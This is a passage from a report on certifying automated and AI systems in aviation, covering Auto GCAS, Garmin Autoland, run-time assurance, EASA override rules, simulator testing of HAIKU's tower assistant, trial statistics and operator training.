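If the pilot had to make the recovery and took five seconds to react, the warning would have to come 2,500 feet higher, at about 3,470 feet, and many safe manoeuvres would trigger it. Automating the recovery therefore reduces false alarms as well as delay.

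Waiting this long also reduces conflict between pilot and machine. By the time the system acts, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so the pilot is probably unconscious, distracted or disoriented. Pilots can override the system, which protects them if, for example, the terrain data are wrong. The override adds little risk because an unconscious pilot cannot use it, though a disoriented pilot could still fight a correct recovery.

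The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service with the US Air Force in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and that Israel would fit it to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals, but the page is undated, so the totals may not include the latest cases.

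These totals count only successes, not unnecessary interventions or aircraft that hit the ground despite the system. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these, but the laboratory helped develop the system. Still, twelve aircraft is a substantial record for a system that acts only when a crash is seconds away. The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

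### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when its cabin rapidly lost pressure. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. The low cabin pressure triggered the aircraft's automatic emergency descent and then Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a deterministic system for landing an aircraft whose pilot cannot fly. Autoland chose an airport near Denver, flew the aircraft there, landed it and stopped it on the runway.

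Autoland's radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious. In a statement printed in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the company that ran the flight said the pilots left the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and faced an "all-or-nothing" choice about the emergency systems. The company said they monitored Autoland and were ready to take over. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* gives the same account, also from the company. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the case.

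The all-or-nothing design made the override less useful. A pilot said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The pilot could not let the system fly while they handled the radio. Garmin had designed the controls mainly for passengers, and wanted to keep frantic ones away from anything that might disconnect the autopilot. This design makes sense when nobody on board can fly, but it works poorly for a crew monitoring the system.

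The Air Current also reports that Garmin and the FAA based Autoland's safety case on pilot incapacitation. A Garmin executive called this situation "post-catastrophic", because the flight would otherwise probably end in a crash. This allowed Garmin to certify Autoland to a lower reliability standard than the automatic landing systems on airliners. The flight manual supplement restricts its use to emergencies resulting from incapacitation. It does not mention that the system cannot perform a go-around, which a monitoring pilot would want to know.

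The same landing system can make one crew safer and another less safe. Suppose Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings (an invented figure). It would save almost every aircraft whose pilots were unconscious. But for a crew who would otherwise land safely 9,999 times out of 10,000, it would make a failed landing ten times as likely. The King Air's pilots, who faced ice, mountains and an unexplained failure, were somewhere in between. Their decision may well have been right, but there is too little published evidence to tell.

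The FAA said it was investigating the event, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the NTSB was as well. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026. Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo's (2026) *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* still counted only one real-world activation. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so for now trust in Autoland has to come from its testing.

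### Could a learned system earn the same authority?

These systems earned their authority by doing a narrow task within known limits, after long testing or service.

| System | Task | A known limit | Testing and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Keep two aircraft apart vertically | Cannot detect aircraft without transponders, such as some gliders | Required on US airliners since the 1990s |
| Auto GCAS | Pull up before hitting the ground | Depends on stored terrain data | Nearly three decades of research; in service since 2014 |
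| Autoland | Make one emergency landing | Cannot go around | Flight tests from 2014; certified in 2020 |

They also act when the alternative is poor. TCAS intervenes after normal separation has failed, Auto GCAS intervenes after the pilot should have pulled up, and Autoland is designed to act when nobody can fly the aircraft. A system that chooses a diversion airport in cruise has no such advantage, because the crew are alert and have time to think.

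A machine-learning system could have a narrow task, but its limits are harder to establish because developers have to discover them by testing. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below the 0.2% in the worked example would therefore take about 1,500 trials without an error. A simulator can run that many quickly, but the trials count only if they resemble the emergencies the system will meet. Developers may also have to repeat the tests after retraining the model.

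A more promising approach is to give final authority to a simpler system. In run-time assurance, a learned system flies the aircraft while a separate monitor checks whether the aircraft can still avoid danger. If it is about to lose that ability, a backup controller takes over. Auto GCAS works this way, with a human pilot in place of the learned system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can verify the monitor and backup without verifying the complex controller, although they still want some confidence in it. According to the 2023 paper on human-AI teaming, run-time assurance is the most likely near-term route to certifying neural networks that control aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights on an F-16 testbed with related safety filters, which intervene only when safety is at risk.

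Run-time assurance needs a danger that software can measure and a manoeuvre that reliably avoids it. Both exist for a collision with the ground. For the camera-based landing system that turned towards a taxiway, a monitor could compare the guidance with GPS and command a go-around. But no simple monitor could have warned the Hanover pilots that the airport was filling up, so run-time assurance would not justify letting a learned system choose the airport by itself.

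### Override at Levels 3A and 3B

EASA's Proposed Issue 3 is still a draft, and its announcement does not set out rules on override. Halldale reports the usual distinction, that people can override the system's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. This is a change from EASA's first concept paper, which Aviation Today (2021) described as letting people override decisions and actions throughout Level 3.

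"Cannot override" might mean that nobody is supervising the flight, or that someone is supervising it but the design prevents them from intervening. The second case needs a stronger justification, because that person may have information the system lacks.

One argument for removing the override is that dividing a function between people and automation causes errors of its own. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant quoted by The Air Current, says that automating the whole function is generally safer. One such error is mode confusion, which The Air Current describes as the likely cause of a 1992 Airbus crash that killed 87 people. Digital engine controls are already fully automated, and they adjust fuel flow more consistently than a pilot could. A remote supervisor also depends on a radio link, which may be slow or fail. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions,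 who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi argues that requiring people to approve every decision could create safety risks. Yi proposes that regulators specify which decisions the system may take alone, which need confirmation, and which emergency decisions people should review afterwards.

The main argument against letting the system act without the operator is that its error rate, *e*, is uncertain. If the collision-avoidance system in the worked example were wrong 2% of the time, ten times the estimate, the same override would prevent ten collisions and cause about five. Engine controls have been in service for decades, but a new learned system could easily be ten times worse than its developers think. Its errors may also be more correlated than pilots' mistakes, since every drone in a fleet may run the same model and fail in the same unusual weather.

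Accountability is a weaker reason to keep an override. A supervisor with two seconds to prevent a collision has no real control. Yi notes that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to affect the outcome. Keeping an override for that person lets investigators blame them but does little to improve safety.

At present, the case is stronger for letting the system act first while keeping the operator's override, as Airbus did with TCAS. An applicant who wants to remove the override should have to estimate both sides of the inequality for each condition in which the system will operate, and show that the result holds even if the error rate is several times higher than expected. For an unsupervised fleet, the applicant could remove human control over individual manoeuvres but keep a way for people to ground every aircraft once a shared fault appears.

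## Testing the system with operators before approval

Whether an override makes a system safer depends on how many of its errors operators correct and how many of its right actions they block. Nobody has service data on this for a new AI system, so the applicant has to test it with operators. Simulator time is expensive and finished software is hard to change, so the cheaper methods come first:

1. Analyse the operator's tasks and list the ways each exchange with the system could fail.
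2. Show mock-ups to operators and fix whatever confuses them.
3. Run simulator trials with representative operators, in normal and abnormal conditions.
4. Include trials in which the AI is wrong and nobody has warned the operators.

Representative operators are a cross-section of the people who will use the system, including recent recruits and people who dislike it. Pilots or controllers who helped design it are useful in the first two steps, but by the last step they know its weak points too well to be representative.

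### What AMC 25.1302 accepts

AMC 25.1302 describes five kinds of evidence for flight deck equipment on large aeroplanes. The table gives illustrative examples for a camera-based landing display.

| Method | What the applicant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Compares the design with one that already has approval | The deviation scales match those of an existing ILS display |
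| Design description | Supplies drawings and explains how the equipment works | The "guidance off" message appears next to the scales |
| Calculation or analysis | Works out a result without a crew | A time budget for a go-around |
| Evaluation | Has pilots try the design in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, before it is final | Pilots notice when the guidance switches off |
| Test | Does the same with equipment that conforms to the final design | The same, with the production display |

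The authority expects more evidence when equipment is novel, complex or closely integrated with other systems, so a learned component should rarely be approved on similarity and description alone. The display may look just like an ILS display, but the neural network behind it can be wrong without any warning. Similarity can therefore support the choice of symbols, but not a claim that pilots will notice errors.

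AMC 25.1302 has no guidance specific to learned models, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on which model errors pilots should face in testing. Boeing's incomplete test of MCAS showed that this choice matters as much as the quality of the simulator.

### A requirement set for human-AI teams

Air traffic control has no equivalent of AMC 25.1302, although many European projects follow a human performance process from the SESAR research programme. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, extended that process to AI assistants. A human factors specialist leads a review team, which includes the design's owner, an AI developer and at least one operator who has tried the system in a simulator or mock-up. The team checks the design against a list of requirements. It then draws a timeline showing the information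 the person and the system each have and the actions each takes, and looks for failures at every step. Each analysis typically takes one to five days.

Kirwan and colleagues tried the process on HAIKU's tower assistant, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA). The timeline exposed problems that are hard to see in a picture of the display. If the connection between ISA and the display fails, the controller keeps seeing an old sequence. Flying school aircraft that arrive unannounced have no electronic flight strip, and ISA does not automatically add them to the sequence. A controller who takes over a shift during a resequencing has to work out immediately which order is current, so the team suggested adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist.

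*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* contains a later version of the list, with 165 requirements in eight areas. EASA's guidance shares 51 of them. The largest area, with 44 requirements, is "sense-making", which covers shared awareness, trustworthy information, explanations and emergencies. Requirements on training and staffing apply only once the design is nearly ready for service. A one-day review of HAIKU's startle assistant raised 27 issues for its designers to consider, including whether its prompts might interfere with other alerts during an emergency.

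Such a review is an easy way to find omissions, but the design team supplies the answers. ISA's designers said its alerts gained the controller's attention. They also judged that it met the requirement to show when a situation was resolved, though they noted that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows that marked a changed sequence.

A later review checked ISA against 95 requirements and found, among other gaps, that it gave no estimate of its uncertainty. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, report that the team did not consider the unmet requirements essential because controllers constantly supervise ISA. That argument is circular unless somebody shows that the controllers catch ISA's errors.

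### Four ways a recommendation can fail

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a way to examine a single exchange in detail. Its example is an invented AI tool that recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the controller and the tool each work out where to fit it in. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example, in which a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

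The analyst draws the person and the machine each as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks standard questions, such as whether the machine's output is accurate, whether a small change in the input changes it a lot, whether it degrades gracefully at the edge of the design conditions, and whether the person uses it as the designer intended. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

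Larwood and colleagues traced the possible causes and effects of a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. The data might be at the edge of the tool's operating envelope, or the sequence might keep changing in response to small changes in the input. The controller might then follow the advice without understanding it, or give up on the tool after several such experiences. The same fault can therefore raise or lower the acceptance rate, so the designer cannot rely on that rate to detect it.

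The table extends the example to four failures, drawing on the hazard analysis of ISA that Stroeve and colleagues describe. The trials in the last column are suggestions.

| Failure | Possible cause | Possible effect | A trial that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives late | A network fault delays it | The controller has already started on another plan, or follows an order that no longer fits the traffic | Delay a recommendation by 20 seconds at peak traffic |
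| The controller does not understand it | The sequence keeps changing | The controller follows it blindly or ignores it | Ask why the tool proposed the change and what would happen without it |
| The controller wrongly accepts it | The tool predicts a landing too late, and the controller is distracted | A departure gets its clearance too close to an arrival, which has to go around | Make one predicted landing 40 seconds too late |
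| The controller wrongly rejects it | The controller overestimates the gap before an arrival | The arrival has to go around | Propose a correct but unusual change |

Whoever scores the trial needs to know the true landing time, because the controller's action alone doesn't show whether overriding ISA was right. Suppose ISA proposes holding a departure until an arrival has landed, and the controller clears the departure anyway. This causes a go-around if ISA's prediction was right, but avoids an unnecessary delay if it was wrong.

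### What to measure, and what each measure misses

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight in general. The lowest requires that people can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The second requires that they can also detect its errors. The highest requires that they override wrong outputs and rely on right ones, ideally so well that the person and the AI together outperform either alone. A trial in which the AI visibly switches off tests only the lowest standard.

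| Measure | How to collect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of wrong outputs | Plant errors and count how many operators reject or correct | Needless rejection of right outputs |
| Time to intervene | Time the interval from the first sign of the error to the correction | Operators who never intervene |
| Awareness probes | Pause the simulator, hide the displays and ask what is happening and what will happen next | Whether operators would act on what they know; expecting questions may also make them more attentive |
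| Workload ratings | Ask operators how demanding the task was | Whether an easy task means good support or less checking |
| Stated trust | Give operators a questionnaire | Whether their trust matches the system's reliability |

No single measure is enough to test a system with operators. *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation* (Bonelli, 2026) describes CODA, an EU project that combines physiological indicators, questionnaires and system logs. The combination is most useful when the measures disagree. If controllers report low workload and high trust, but the logs show that they stopped checking the system's output, the designer has found a problem that averaging the three measures would hide.

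Detection needs particular care, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. Researchers often combine the two rejection rates into a single measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong outputs rejected) − *z*(share of right outputs rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In this invented example, two controllers each receive 100 recommendations:

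| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | 9 | 7 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 90) | 30 | 2 |
| *d*′ | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Controller A catches more errors than Controller B, but largely because A is suspicious of the tool, while B is better at telling right advice from wrong. Which controller is safer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the applicant should report both rates as well as *d*′.

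The number of planted errors affects the result too. Operators who find that one recommendation in ten is wrong will start looking for errors, and will probably catch more than they would in service, where an error might appear once a year. Only the first error shows how an unsuspecting operator behaves. The researchers can still learn from later errors, but should analyse them separately. Some operators should also do the same work without the AI, because otherwise the researchers cannot tell whether the AI caused a mistake or the scenario was hard.

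### What HAIKU tested

HAIKU ran from 2022 to 2025 and built six prototypes, four of them for cockpits or air traffic. It had completed a first round of validation on all six by February 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The four differed widely in maturity. The assistant for coordinating drones and air taxis contained no AI, so the researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the machine's part. The diversion assistant COMBI reached level 4 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning its components worked in a laboratory. Of the four, ISA got closest to operational use, at level 5 to 6.

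Only one part of ISA learns from data. It predicts how many seconds remain before each arrival lands, and conventional optimisation software then chooses the order. The developers trained the prediction model on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic at Alicante in Spain, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. The strips blink for ten seconds after a change, which stands if the controller does not respond. The controller still has to clear each aircraft by radio, so an unnoticed change does not move an aircraft by itself.

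In the spring of 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years' experience tried ISA one at a time in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. After training on ISA, each worked through a long scenario that included a peak of 40 arrivals and departures an hour, and could choose whether to use the tool. The researchers then interviewed them.

Controllers liked the explanations and saw ISA as an additional safety net because it flagged potential conflicts early. All agreed that it adapted to their decisions. Some wanted explanations sooner so they had more time to react. They also asked for more prominent sequence changes, less lag and a clearer meaning for the blinking and exclamation marks, and they found ISA rather cautious. Stroeve and colleagues judge that ISA currently has a neutral effect on efficiency, although it was built partly to improve efficiency.

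These results come mainly from interviews. They show that experienced controllers could work with ISA and were willing to, but they include no detection rates or intervention times. The simulation also left out the most important test, which was whether controllers would notice when ISA was wrong. Three controllers, a tower supervisor and two human factors specialists had spent a day looking for hazards before the simulation. They considered a false alarm more serious than a missed conflict, since it could lead to a dangerous sequence, and they recommended trials to see whether controllers would notice ISA's errors. More than a year after the simulation, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that this "has yet to be tested".

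After the hazard analysis, the controllers were confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures. They may be right, but the Hanover pilots were also experienced, so experience may not be enough. The simulator also could not show how accurate the prediction model is with real traffic, because the model was trained on simulated flights at the same airport.

In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues describe a small trial of a cockpit assistant for startled pilots. Two of its developers also worked on HAIKU's startle assistant, and FOCUS appears to be an early version of it. FOCUS puts coloured boxes around flight instruments that the pilot has neglected, and removes each box once an eye tracker detects that the pilot has looked at it. It also guides the pilot's breathing with a pulsing green light and simulates a calm heartbeat with a vibrating wristband.

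Five pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone. All faced a lightning strike on final approach that disconnected the automation, and three also dealt with cargo that shifted just after take-off. The lightning startled the pilots as intended, with average ratings of 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise on a ten-point scale. They found the highlighted instruments useful, and one said that he would otherwise have missed a change in speed. But they had little attention to spare for breathing exercises, and none noticed the wristband. They were unsure whether the assistant reduced the harmful effects of startle.

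The eye tracker also failed several times to register that a pilot was looking at the heading or the runway alignment, so red boxes stayed around instruments the pilot had already checked. A mock-up with perfect eye tracking would not have revealed this problem. Pilots said the boxes could be overwhelming and left them unsure where to look first.

The experimenters decided when a pilot was startled, because the detection software did not exist yet. This is a reasonable way to test whether the help is useful before building the detector. However, a real detector will sometimes interrupt a calm pilot or miss a startled one, and this test of FOCUS could not include those errors.

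### The 2026 assessment framework

A system can do well in one kind of test and badly in another, so Stroeve and colleagues propose a framework for deciding whether the overall result is good enough to continue. It covers ten areas, including safety, human factors, resilience, security, efficiency and liability. Assessors set criteria for each area, describe the system and the people around it, and list what can vary or go wrong. They build critical scenarios from that list, assess each area against them, and rate it as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence is too weak to choose between two ratings, they give both, then either gather better evidence or send the design back.

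Reporting uncertainty in this way is the framework's most useful feature, because an average score would hide areas that nobody has properly tested. Testing several areas with the same scenarios also reveals trade-offs. For example, ISA might become more efficient if it adapted to each controller's style, but a controller who had set it to allow smaller margins could face greater liability after an accident.

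The trial application covered seven areas at two stages of ISA's development. At the early stage, the evidence on five of them was too weak to rule out any rating. By the final stage, the assessors had ruled out "unacceptable" for safety, human factors, resilience and accountability, but not for responsibility or liability. The evidence did not show that any area was better than tolerable. The assessors concluded that ISA was not ready for testing in an operational environment, and recommended simulations with erroneous advice, data from real operations and a way to show how certain ISA's advice is.

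The safety rating looks generous. One factor the assessors list is that controllers may not detect ISA's errors, which could contribute to a runway incursion. It is hard to see how they could rule out an unacceptable result without testing whether controllers detect those errors. However, they call the ratings illustrative, and their decision to hold ISA back was sound.

Developers might skip the most informative work, the simulation, because it takes much longer than the hazard analysis. In this application, the hazard analysis took one day, while the simulation took about 90 days with eight people, including preparation and analysis. Stroeve and colleagues have not compared their framework with other methods, and they applied no quantitative methods to ISA. The framework excludes systems that keep learning in service, and Stroeve and colleagues have not studied how it would work for generative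 AI.

They suggest that computer models of controllers, pilots and aircraft could later be run many times to estimate the probability of a runway incursion and find dangerous combinations of delays and errors. But even a million runs with a modelled controller only show what follows from the model's assumptions, including how often controllers notice a mistake, which still has to be measured with real controllers.

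### How much can 30 crews prove?

Suppose 30 crews each meet one planted error without warning, and all 30 intervene correctly. If each crew has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If crews failed nearly one time in ten, a trial of 30 would still show no failures about one time in 20.

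| Crews, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for eight crews shows what ISA's trial could have established if it had included an error and every controller had caught it. At the other end of the table, testing 3,000 crews would take six years at two crews a day and 250 working days a year. If one of those crews failed, the applicant would need about 4,700 to support the same claim.

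Giving 30 crews 100 errors each is much cheaper, but it does not provide 3,000 independent trials, because a crew that misses one error is more likely to miss another. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 trials per crew and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide as much information as about 275 independent ones. Even if no crew failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. The crews would also stop being surprised by errors long before the hundredth.

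### What approval can rest on

The result from 30 crews is still useful if the safety case does not rely on it too heavily. Suppose a landing system produces a dangerous output with no warning once in 100,000 flight hours, and the target is one uncorrected output in 10 million. Crews would have to catch 99% of the errors, but a perfect result from 30 crews supports a catch rate of only about 90%. The applicant could add an independent monitor that catches 90% of the errors before they reach the display, instead of recruiting another 270 crews. Engineers can test a monitor on thousands of recorded approaches, which they cannot do with people. If the monitor catches 90% of the errors and the crew catches 90% of the rest, the system just meets the target.

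That calculation assumes that the AI, the monitor and the crew fail independently, and they may not. Suppose the AI errs once in 1,000 approaches, and crews miss 5% of its errors in clear-weather trials. Multiplying the two gives one missed error in 20,000 approaches. But if 80% of the AI's errors occur in haze, when crews miss 40% of them, the rate is:

0.001 × (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.00033

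This is about one in 3,000, nearly seven times worse. Haze that confuses a camera may also hide the runway from the pilots, and wrong advice can steer their attention away from the evidence against it. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues make a related criticism of fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to combine probabilities in safety assessments. They consider fault trees unsuitable for human performance because they cannot deal well enough with dependencies and with events that unfold over time.

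EASA's guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes already advises against putting numerical probabilities on crew errors, but it lets the applicant assume that the crew will act correctly if the task does not need exceptional skill or strength. In a calculation, that amounts to giving the crew a reliability of 100%, which is hard to defend after the 737 MAX accidents.

A safety case should therefore treat human intervention as a safeguard with a limited and uncertain effect. The applicant can report the trial results and conditions, claim no more than the low end of the effect those results support, and check whether the system would still be acceptable if operators performed considerably worse. If the system would no longer be acceptable with crews catching 80% of errors instead of 90%, the design depends too heavily on them.

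Approval should then depend mostly on things that engineers can test more thoroughly, such as limits on what the system may do, independent monitors and a simple backup. The failure analysis should link every serious failure to a design change or a trial. Trials with operators remain essential because they reveal problems that calculations would miss, such as the red boxes that would not go away. If three crews out of 30 miss an error for the same reason, the designer knows what to fix. After the fix, the applicant has to start counting again with new crews, because the 27 successful crews used the old design.

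## Training operators and monitoring how they use the system

Approval trials last days and usually involve crews who have just finished training on the system, but operators may then use it for years. In that time they forget some of what they learned, developers update the model, and airports and traffic change. Good trial results therefore go out of date unless somebody keeps the operators' understanding current and checks how they use the system.

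### What training adds to the display

A display can show one result and perhaps the reason for it, but it has little room to explain how the system generally reaches its results. It also gives the operator no practice in taking over.

For ISA, HAIKU's tower assistant, training could add this to the explanations on the display (the wording is an illustration):

> ISA estimates how many seconds remain before each arrival lands, using patterns it learned from simulated traffic. Ordinary software then uses these estimates to work out the landing order. If an estimate is wrong, the order may be wrong too. ISA does not automatically include flying school aircraft that arrive unannounced. If its connection fails, your strips will keep showing the old order.

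A controller can use this without knowing what a neural network is. The rest of the training has to be practical. Controllers should practise handling a busy period in which ISA stops working halfway through changing the order of aircraft, because they then have to sort out a partly revised order while traffic keeps arriving.

### Explaining the system to oneself

EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for the knowledge from training that lets operators work out for themselves why the system acted as it did. EASA also suggests telling operators beforehand how their airline has customised the system. In an emergency, they can use this knowledge without taking time to read an explanation on a screen.

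If ISA moves a departure behind an arrival, a controller who knows about the landing estimates can infer that the arrival's estimated landing time is now earlier. The controller can then check the arriving aircraft's speed and decide whether the new estimate is plausible, instead of seeing only that the order has changed.

However, an operator's own explanation may be convincing but wrong. The controller might assume that ISA delayed the departure because of turbulence behind another aircraft, since a colleague would have delayed it for that reason. EASA's objective on valid explanations applies to the explanations the system gives, not to operators' own.

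Instructors can test operators' explanations of the system by replaying a recorded situation with one detail changed, such as an arriving aircraft's speed, and asking what the system will do and why. They then run the system and compare its output with the operator's prediction. They should keep a separate score for cases in which the system errs. If ISA is right in 95 cases out of 100, a controller who always predicts the right order will score 95% but foresee none of the errors.

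### What EASA expects

Under objective ET-07 of EASA's guidance, the applicant identifies the new skills operators need by comparing how they worked before with what the system requires. Operators learn these skills through theoretical and practical training, then work with a mentor on the job. Under ET-08, the applicant assesses which existing skills operators might lose and provides ways to keep them, such as practice in a controlled environment. EASA expects stricter measures at Level 2B than at Level 2A. Organisations that operate AI systems should ensure that licences and certificates take account of AI (ORG-08).

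EASA lists topics that everyone from designers to operators should learn, including basic AI concepts, AI levels, human factors, ethics and information security. Instructors, examiners, inspectors and senior managers need this training too. The training would help a manager decide whether to buy a system, but a pilot could complete all of it without learning that a particular diversion assistant does not account for traffic. EASA says very little about training for specific systems, which is the most important part, so manufacturers and airlines will have to write it themselves.

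EASA's planned second rulemaking proposal would be the natural place for binding licensing requirements.

### Practising failures without warning

In the 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, pilots handled emergencies they had practised much less consistently when the emergencies were unexpected. When an instructor announces that the landing guidance is about to fail, pilots practise responding to the failure but not recognising it. If a learned system gives no warning before it fails, recognising the failure may be harder than responding to it.

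A Dutch simulator experiment from 2018 tested unpredictable, varied training as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots flew 14 short practice runs in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft, with an engine or rudder failure in each. Ten of them knew what would fail and practised each failure several times in a row, with little variation. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order and varying conditions, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

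All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine lost most of its thrust and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The varied group had generally taken longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by performance in those sessions might have chosen the worse one.

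The pilots practised for only about half an hour and took the test soon afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. The two groups did about equally well in a separate test with a false airspeed reading, which neither had practised. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to cope with surprises in general.

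For AI, this suggests that instructors should vary failures that share a principle, such as recommendations that leave out something important. A diversion assistant's recommendation could fail to account for traffic in one session and a closed runway in the next, so that pilots learn to check for missing factors. Pilots would probably need separate practice with other kinds of failure, such as an out-of-date weather report. Both experiments used conventional aircraft, so researchers would still need to test this approach with a machine-learning system.

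### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Their skill at reading instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows pilots what control inputs to make.

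Pilots retained the thinking skills needed for manual flying less well. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the approach.

The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the alerts that normally announce them.

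| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not resolve it before it affected the flight. Pilots who said they practised responding to puzzling indications in recurrent training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures, which would fit the Dutch result.

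About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots may lose skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but people whose minds wander may make more mistakes even if their skills have not declined. The researchers also had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they could not measure how much each had forgotten.

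AI tools that choose airports or sequence traffic take over the kind of thinking that held up worst in this experiment. An hour of hand flying would do little to preserve it. Pilots would need to practise choosing diversion airports without the assistant, and controllers would need to practise sequencing busy traffic themselves. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots could monitor automation more actively. Because they question whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails, regular practice without the tool looks like the safer choice.

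Some evidence from outside aviation suggests that people who use AI lose skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, gradually lose the abilities they need for oversight. They cite studies that link sustained AI use with weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

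This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary or relies on self-reports. One study it cites found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is at most weak evidence that a controller would miss a conflict.

The most important concern for aviation is that beginners who learn a task with AI may never develop the expertise to supervise it, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. The 747 pilots had learned conventional navigation before they depended on computers, and Casner and colleagues caution that the findings from these pilots may not hold if future pilots get less basic training. A controller who has always worked with ISA would have no earlier skill to refresh. Trainees should therefore become competent at the task before they start using the tool.

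### What to record, and for whom

Records from service show how operators actually use the system, beyond the abilities they demonstrate in simulator training. Under EASA's objective EXP-08, these records should include the outputs of the system's own monitors. Under EXP-09, there should be a means to record and retrieve whatever is needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the operator. Recording should start and stop automatically. Analysts should be able to find each departure from expected behaviour, see when it happened and how serious it was, and reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it.

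EASA distinguishes three uses of the data.

| User | Main question | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Airline or air traffic service provider | Are our operators using the system safely? | Routine operations, for individual deviations and long-term trends |
| Applicant | Does the system still perform as it did at approval? | Data from daily operation, including changes in the inputs |
| Accident investigators | What led to this event? | One event in detail, possibly including voice recordings and images of the operator's workstation |

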